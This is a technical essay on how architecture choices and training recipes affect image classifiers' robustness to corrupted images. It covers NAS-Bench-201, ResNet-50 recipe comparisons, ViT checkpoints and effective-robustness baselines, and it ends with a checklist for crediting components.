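Koddenbrock and colleagues state in their summary that higher resolution lowers robustness on every task, but in their results the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 has a lower mCE than the 224-pixel baseline on all six. OpenAI released only one ViT-L/14 for 224-pixel images and trained it with QuickGELU, a fast approximation of GELU. The baseline and the paper's QuickGELU version are therefore probably the same weights, with the baseline run using the wrong activation function. Compared with the QuickGELU version, the 336-pixel network does better on only two tasks. The results therefore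 don't show whether larger images help, and the apparent benefit of QuickGELU probably comes only from loading the weights correctly.

### Every architecture in NAS-Bench-201

Testing an exhaustive set of architectures avoids the selection bias that comes from studying only the networks people chose to publish. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested every design in NAS-Bench-201, a collection built for research on automated architecture search. All networks share the same overall layout and differ only in a small repeated cell.

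The cell in NAS-Bench-201 has an input, two inner points and an output, joined by six connections. Each connection is one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, an unchanged copy or nothing. There are $5^6=15{,}625$ combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. NAS-Bench-201 trained all of them for 200 epochs with the same recipe, using only flips and crops as augmentation. Jung and colleagues tested these networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, with 15 corruptions at five severities.

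Accuracy under corruption varies widely across the set, and for most corruptions the gap between the average and best networks grows with severity. Much of this variation follows clean accuracy. Jung and colleagues found that clean accuracy has a more nearly linear relationship with average corruption accuracy than with accuracy under attack. Networks with more convolution weights in the cell also tend to be more robust.

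The paper shows the spread at equal clean accuracy in a scatter plot but gives no figure for it. Its search experiments indicate the size of the spread among the best networks. The highest clean accuracy in the set is 94.68% on CIFAR-10, and the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is 58.55%. A search for clean accuracy alone found networks that averaged 94.65% on clean images and 56.90% on corrupted ones, about 1.7 points below the best corruption result. Part of this gap may be luck, because the benchmark holds only one trained network per design and dataset, and the best of 6,466 results probably benefited from a fortunate run.

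Jung and colleagues emphasize a much larger range in accuracy under adversarial attack, from about 20% to 41% for networks with the same number of weights, but this isn't evidence about corruption error.

Their set also allows exact comparisons of small changes. Any single change to the cell with the best clean accuracy lowers its corruption accuracy. Two changes turn it into the cell with the best corruption accuracy. One removes the 3×3 convolution between the input and the second inner point, and the other replaces the 1×1 convolution between the first inner point and the output with a 3×3 one. Together they leave the number of 3×3 convolutions unchanged, so the arrangement of these convolutions matters as well as their number.

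Similarly, among the 408 designs with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, most of the 20 that perform best under corruption place the two convolutions one after the other. Two stacked 3×3 convolutions have a receptive field 5 positions wide, compared with 3 for two side by side. This fits the kernel ablations, in which enlarging small kernels lowered corruption error. However, stacking also adds an activation between the layers, so the receptive field is not the only difference.

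NAS-Bench-201 can't test most of the other design elements because its networks all use the same stem and have no self-attention or kernels larger than 3×3, and CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide.

Jung and colleagues ranked all the networks under each corruption at medium severity and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of network pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The rankings for different kinds of corruption were mostly uncorrelated. A design that ranks highly under Gaussian noise, the only corruption in the survey of 1,174 models, may therefore rank poorly under fog or blur.

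## Changing the training recipe while the architecture stays fixed

Surveys of published networks can't fully separate the effect of a design from the effect of how its makers trained it. Researchers can measure the effect of training more directly by keeping one architecture, changing only the training, and recording how much corruption error changes. The size of that change gives a reference for judging the gains from stems, kernels and layer counts.

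### ResNet-50 with the standard recipe and the DeiT recipe

Benz and colleagues measured a corruption error of 60.8% for the standard ResNet-50, trained for 90 epochs with little augmentation. Wang and colleagues got 51.2% with the DeiT recipe, which is 9.6 points lower.

This comparison is fair only if both groups averaged over the same corruptions, which they almost certainly did. Benz and colleagues used the 15 standard ones. Wang and colleagues don't give a number, and including the four corruptions meant for tuning would matter. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) averaged over all 19 in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, and their errors for three ResNet-50s are 1.4 to 2.5 points lower than those Benz and colleagues found for the same models, probably with the same weights. The errors Wang and colleagues report for DeiT-S, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T show no such shift and lie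 within about half a point of what the published mCE values imply for the 15 standard corruptions.

The DeiT training recipe lowers the standard ResNet-50's corruption error from 60.8% to 51.2%. Wider stages and depthwise blocks lower it to an average of 48.7%. The P16 stem, large kernels and fewer layers together lower it to 41.7%, which completes the change to the Robust-ResNets. The recipe accounts for 9.6 of the 19.1 points, and the last three design changes account for 7.0.

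### 48 versions of ResNet-50

Gavrikov and Keuper collected 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in training. They excluded networks trained on external data and those with any architectural change, even a different activation function. They tested all 48 on one system with the same image preparation and left the ImageNet-C images at their stored size. Some earlier studies resized and cropped these images a second time, which loses detail, so figures from different papers can differ for that reason alone.

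The table shows a selection. A1, A2 and A3 are training recipes for ResNet-50 from *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021), which did not include tests on ImageNet-C. PixMix blends training images with fractals and similar pictures, and DeepAugment distorts them by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly altered weights.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Error, ImageNet-C, 19 corruptions (%) | Error, ImageNet-C-bar (%) |
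|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 epochs | 76.2 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| A3, 100 epochs on 160-pixel images | 77.6 | 59.0 | 56.8 |
| A2, 300 epochs | 79.8 | 51.0 | 52.2 |
| A1, 600 epochs | 80.1 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 49.2 | 53.8 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.1 | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 40.5 | 48.7 |
| Adversarial training, 4 of 255 brightness levels | 63.9 | 66.3 | 63.4 |

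Error on ImageNet-C ranges from 40.5% to 71.2% across the collection, although every network has the same architecture. Chance explains very little of this roughly 31-point range. One network was adversarially trained with an attack strength of zero, which is ordinary training by another group, and its error is 59.1%, compared with 58.9% for the standard network.

Benz and colleagues measured an error of 41.9% over the 15 standard corruptions for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. DeiT-S has an error of 42.8%, and the four Robust-ResNets average 41.7%. Training alone can therefore bring an unmodified ResNet-50, with its old stem, 3×3 kernels, three activations per block and batch normalization, to about the same corruption error as these networks, though its clean accuracy is about four points lower than theirs.

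Some of that gain depends on which corruptions the test contains. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 18.4 points on ImageNet-C but by only 11.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. PixMix lowers it by 11.9 points on ImageNet-C and 19.8 on ImageNet-C-bar, perhaps because its fractals have more in common with the patterns of ImageNet-C-bar. The A1 recipe lowers the error by nearly the same amount on both, 9.8 and 9.3 points.

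Better clean accuracy doesn't guarantee any of this. A3 raises clean accuracy by 1.4 points and leaves the ImageNet-C error where it was.

Gavrikov and Keuper also looked for a single trait that would explain which networks generalize well. One candidate was shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and texture conflict. Lau and colleagues had suggested it as a reason why large kernels help. DeepAugment with AugMix raises shape bias from the standard network's 0.21 to 0.52, while a recent torchvision recipe lowers it to 0.17, yet both reduce the error by at least 8.9 points. Sensitivity to low frequencies was no better as a general predictor. A component that raises shape bias or filters out fine detail therefore still has to be tested on corrupted images.

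### Recipe and pretraining data in ViT-B/16

Kim and colleagues list ViT-B/16 checkpoints at 224 pixels that allow a similar comparison for a transformer, but only under severe Gaussian noise.

| Recipe | Pretraining data | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | none | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| AugReg | none | 79.2 | 62.2 |
| Original ViT recipe | ImageNet-21K | 81.8 | 60.9 |
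| AugReg | ImageNet-21K | 84.5 | 71.2 |
| AugReg2 | ImageNet-21K | 85.1 | 74.5 |

SAM is an optimizer that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, and it was originally used without strong augmentation. AugReg comes from a study of augmentation and regularization for ViTs. AugReg2 fine-tunes the pretrained AugReg weights again with more augmentation.

With the data held fixed, changing the recipe changes accuracy under noise by 5.1 points without pretraining and by up to 13.6 points with it. Between the two AugReg checkpoints, the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K is 9.0 points more accurate under noise, but part of that gap may come from different AugReg settings. More data doesn't make up for a weak recipe under noise, since the original recipe with 14 million extra images does slightly worse than AugReg without them, even though its clean accuracy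 is 2.6 points higher.

For comparison, doubling the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels worsens ViT-B's results under noise by 3.8 to 5.9 points when the checkpoint labels are otherwise identical. The choice of checkpoint can easily have a larger effect, and can reverse the ranking of two architectures.

### Why a shared recipe also favours one side

Training every network the same way, as Wang and colleagues did, doesn't settle the matter, because a shared recipe can favour one side, as it did in the tests of Bai and colleagues. Wightman and colleagues express the problem by writing a measured accuracy as

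$$\text{accuracy}=f(A,T,N)$$

where $A$ is the architecture, $T$ the training procedure and $N$ the measurement noise. The best $T$ for one architecture need not be the best for another.

"ResNet Strikes Back" compares training procedures for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. It describes considerable effort to find the best 300-epoch procedure for each network at the same batch size, which produced A2 for ResNet-50 and T2 for DeiT-S. Both networks were then trained with both procedures.

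| Network | ImageNet accuracy, A2 / T2 (%) | ImageNet-V2 accuracy, A2 / T2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 / 79.2 | 67.9 / 67.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 / 80.4 | 68.1 / 69.2 |

ResNet-50 is more accurate on the usual test images under A2 but trails by 1.2 points under T2. Its lead under A2 is also fragile. Wightman and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-50s with A2 and different seeds and found a mean accuracy of 79.7% with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the run in the table scored slightly above average.

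A short training recipe can bias the comparison much more. A3 raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.1% but lowers that of ViT-S, the same network as DeiT-S, from 79.8% to 73.8%. With A3 as the common recipe, the ResNet would lead by 4.3 points. The 100-epoch recipe that Tang and colleagues used in RobustART probably biased its comparison in the same way.

Individual settings also matter. When Wightman and colleagues raised A2's learning rate from 0.002 to 0.005 and changed nothing else, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 79.9%. Clean accuracy fell by about the same amount with a P16 stem in Wang and colleagues' ablations. A learning rate chosen for the new stem might recover some of that loss, but nobody has checked.

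The DeiT recipe was tuned for a transformer. Its settings differ from A2's mainly in how strongly they distort and regularize.

| Setting | Standard | DeiT | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 300 | 300 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | LAMB |
| RandAugment strength | none | 9 | 7 |
| Mixup parameter (higher values blend images more evenly) | none | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of random erasing | none | 25% | none |
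| Stochastic depth | none | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50's clean accuracy (%) | 76.1 | 78.4 | 79.8 |

A2 also uses a different loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. ResNet-50's clean accuracy is 1.4 points higher with A2 than with DeiT's recipe, so it doesn't reach its best clean accuracy in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. But this probably doesn't inflate its corruption error, because the A2 network's 51.0% over 19 corruptions corresponds to roughly 52.4% to 53.5% over the standard 15, slightly worse than the 51.2% from the DeiT recipe. Stronger distortion during training seems to help more on corrupted images than on clean ones.

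Some of the training distortions also resemble the test corruptions. RandAugment changes brightness and contrast, and its sharpness operation can soften an image slightly, as blur does. In RobustART, AugMix helped Mixer-B/16 far more than ResNet-50, so an architecture may appear more robust partly because it benefits more from a particular augmentation.

### Effective robustness of the P16 stem

Wang and colleagues' P16 stem lowers both corruption error and clean accuracy, so its effective robustness rises by more than its raw corruption error falls. A trend line through two ResNets gives only a rough estimate of this gain, and adding a third ResNet makes the line slightly more reliable.

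Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-200 share the DeiT recipe. On the logit scale, a least-squares line through the three is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{corrupted accuracy})=1.53\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{clean accuracy})-1.96$$

and it passes within half a point of each. The Inverted network with its original stem has 80.0% clean accuracy. The line predicts 54.0% on corrupted images and the network reaches 52.3%, so its effective robustness is −1.7 points. With the P16 stem, clean accuracy falls to 77.9% and the prediction falls to 49.1%, but the network reaches 57.5%. Its effective robustness is now 8.4 points.

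The next table gives the same calculation for more networks, averaged over the four block types where there are four. The baseline in the last column is instead a line through ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 trained with the standard recipe.

| Network, DeiT recipe | Effective robustness, DeiT-recipe baseline (points) | Effective robustness, standard-recipe baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −1.5 | 6.9 |
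| Depthwise networks, ResNet stem | −2.0 | 7.7 |
| Depthwise networks, P16 stem | 6.8 | 14.9 |
| Depthwise networks, all three changes | 5.8 | 15.2 |
| DeiT-S | 3.7 | 13.5 |

The P16 stem adds 8.9 points of effective robustness measured against the first baseline and 7.2 against the second, both more than the raw gain of 5.1 points. Against the first baseline, the stem adds at least 8 points in every block type, and P16 alone has slightly more effective robustness than all three changes together, although its raw error is 1.9 points higher. The large kernels and the removed layers mostly recover the clean accuracy lost with the stem.

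### How the baseline and the data change the answer

The two columns differ by eight to ten points in every row. An ordinary ResNet-50 looks highly robust against the older baseline, at 6.9 points, but slightly below average against the newer one. The training recipe causes this gap, so differences between matched networks are more reliable than the absolute values.

Even a matched baseline has weaknesses. The DeiT-recipe line is based on three ResNets from another group, and Wang and colleagues' own ResNet-50 falls 1.5 points below it. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues fitted separate lines for three architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that the lines coincide for some corruptions but not others, even when the corruptions are as similar in frequency as brightness and contrast. A line fitted to ResNets may therefore be the wrong baseline for a transformer.

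An average over 15 corruptions can hide the absence of a trend for individual corruptions. In experiments with three pruning methods, which remove most of a network's weights, the slope between clean accuracy and accuracy under changed brightness was between 0.9 and 1.0 for all three. For Gaussian noise, the slopes were 0.55, 0.24 and −1.16, and the fits were poor. The negative slope implies that a network that gets worse on clean images gets better on noisy ones, and such a line is of little use for predicting how any single design will perform.

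Pretraining also complicates comparisons between architectures. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues list larger and more diverse pretraining data as one of the few known ways to rise above the trend, along with pruning and augmentation that imitates the test. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K and compared with networks trained only on ImageNet can therefore gain effective robustness even if its design contributes nothing. Pretraining the baseline models too only partly solves this, because the benefit depends on the architecture, as the much larger gain of ViT-B/16 in RobustART showed.

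### A checklist for crediting a component

A study that credits a component with lower corruption error should do the following:

1. Train the network with and without the component on the same data and with the same recipe. Weights downloaded from two different papers rarely meet this condition.
2. Tune each version separately as well, with the same number of trials for each, and report both sets of results. Use the four extra corruptions for this, not the 15 test corruptions. A gain that appears only under the shared recipe may belong to the recipe.
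3. Run several seeds for every version, including the intermediate ones. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, as in the Robust-ResNets, three runs of each version can resolve a difference of about 0.6 points, and five runs about 0.5. Over the 100 seeds of Wightman and colleagues, accuracy spanned 0.5 points on the ordinary test set but 1.3 on ImageNet-V2, so shifted images may need more seeds.
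4. Report clean accuracy next to corruption error. If the component changes both, calculate effective robustness from baseline models with the same recipe and pretraining data, and name those models.
5. Publish the error for each corruption, and preferably for ImageNet-C-bar too. An average can't distinguish a stem that filters noise from a network that has merely learned to cope with the contrast changes in its training images.
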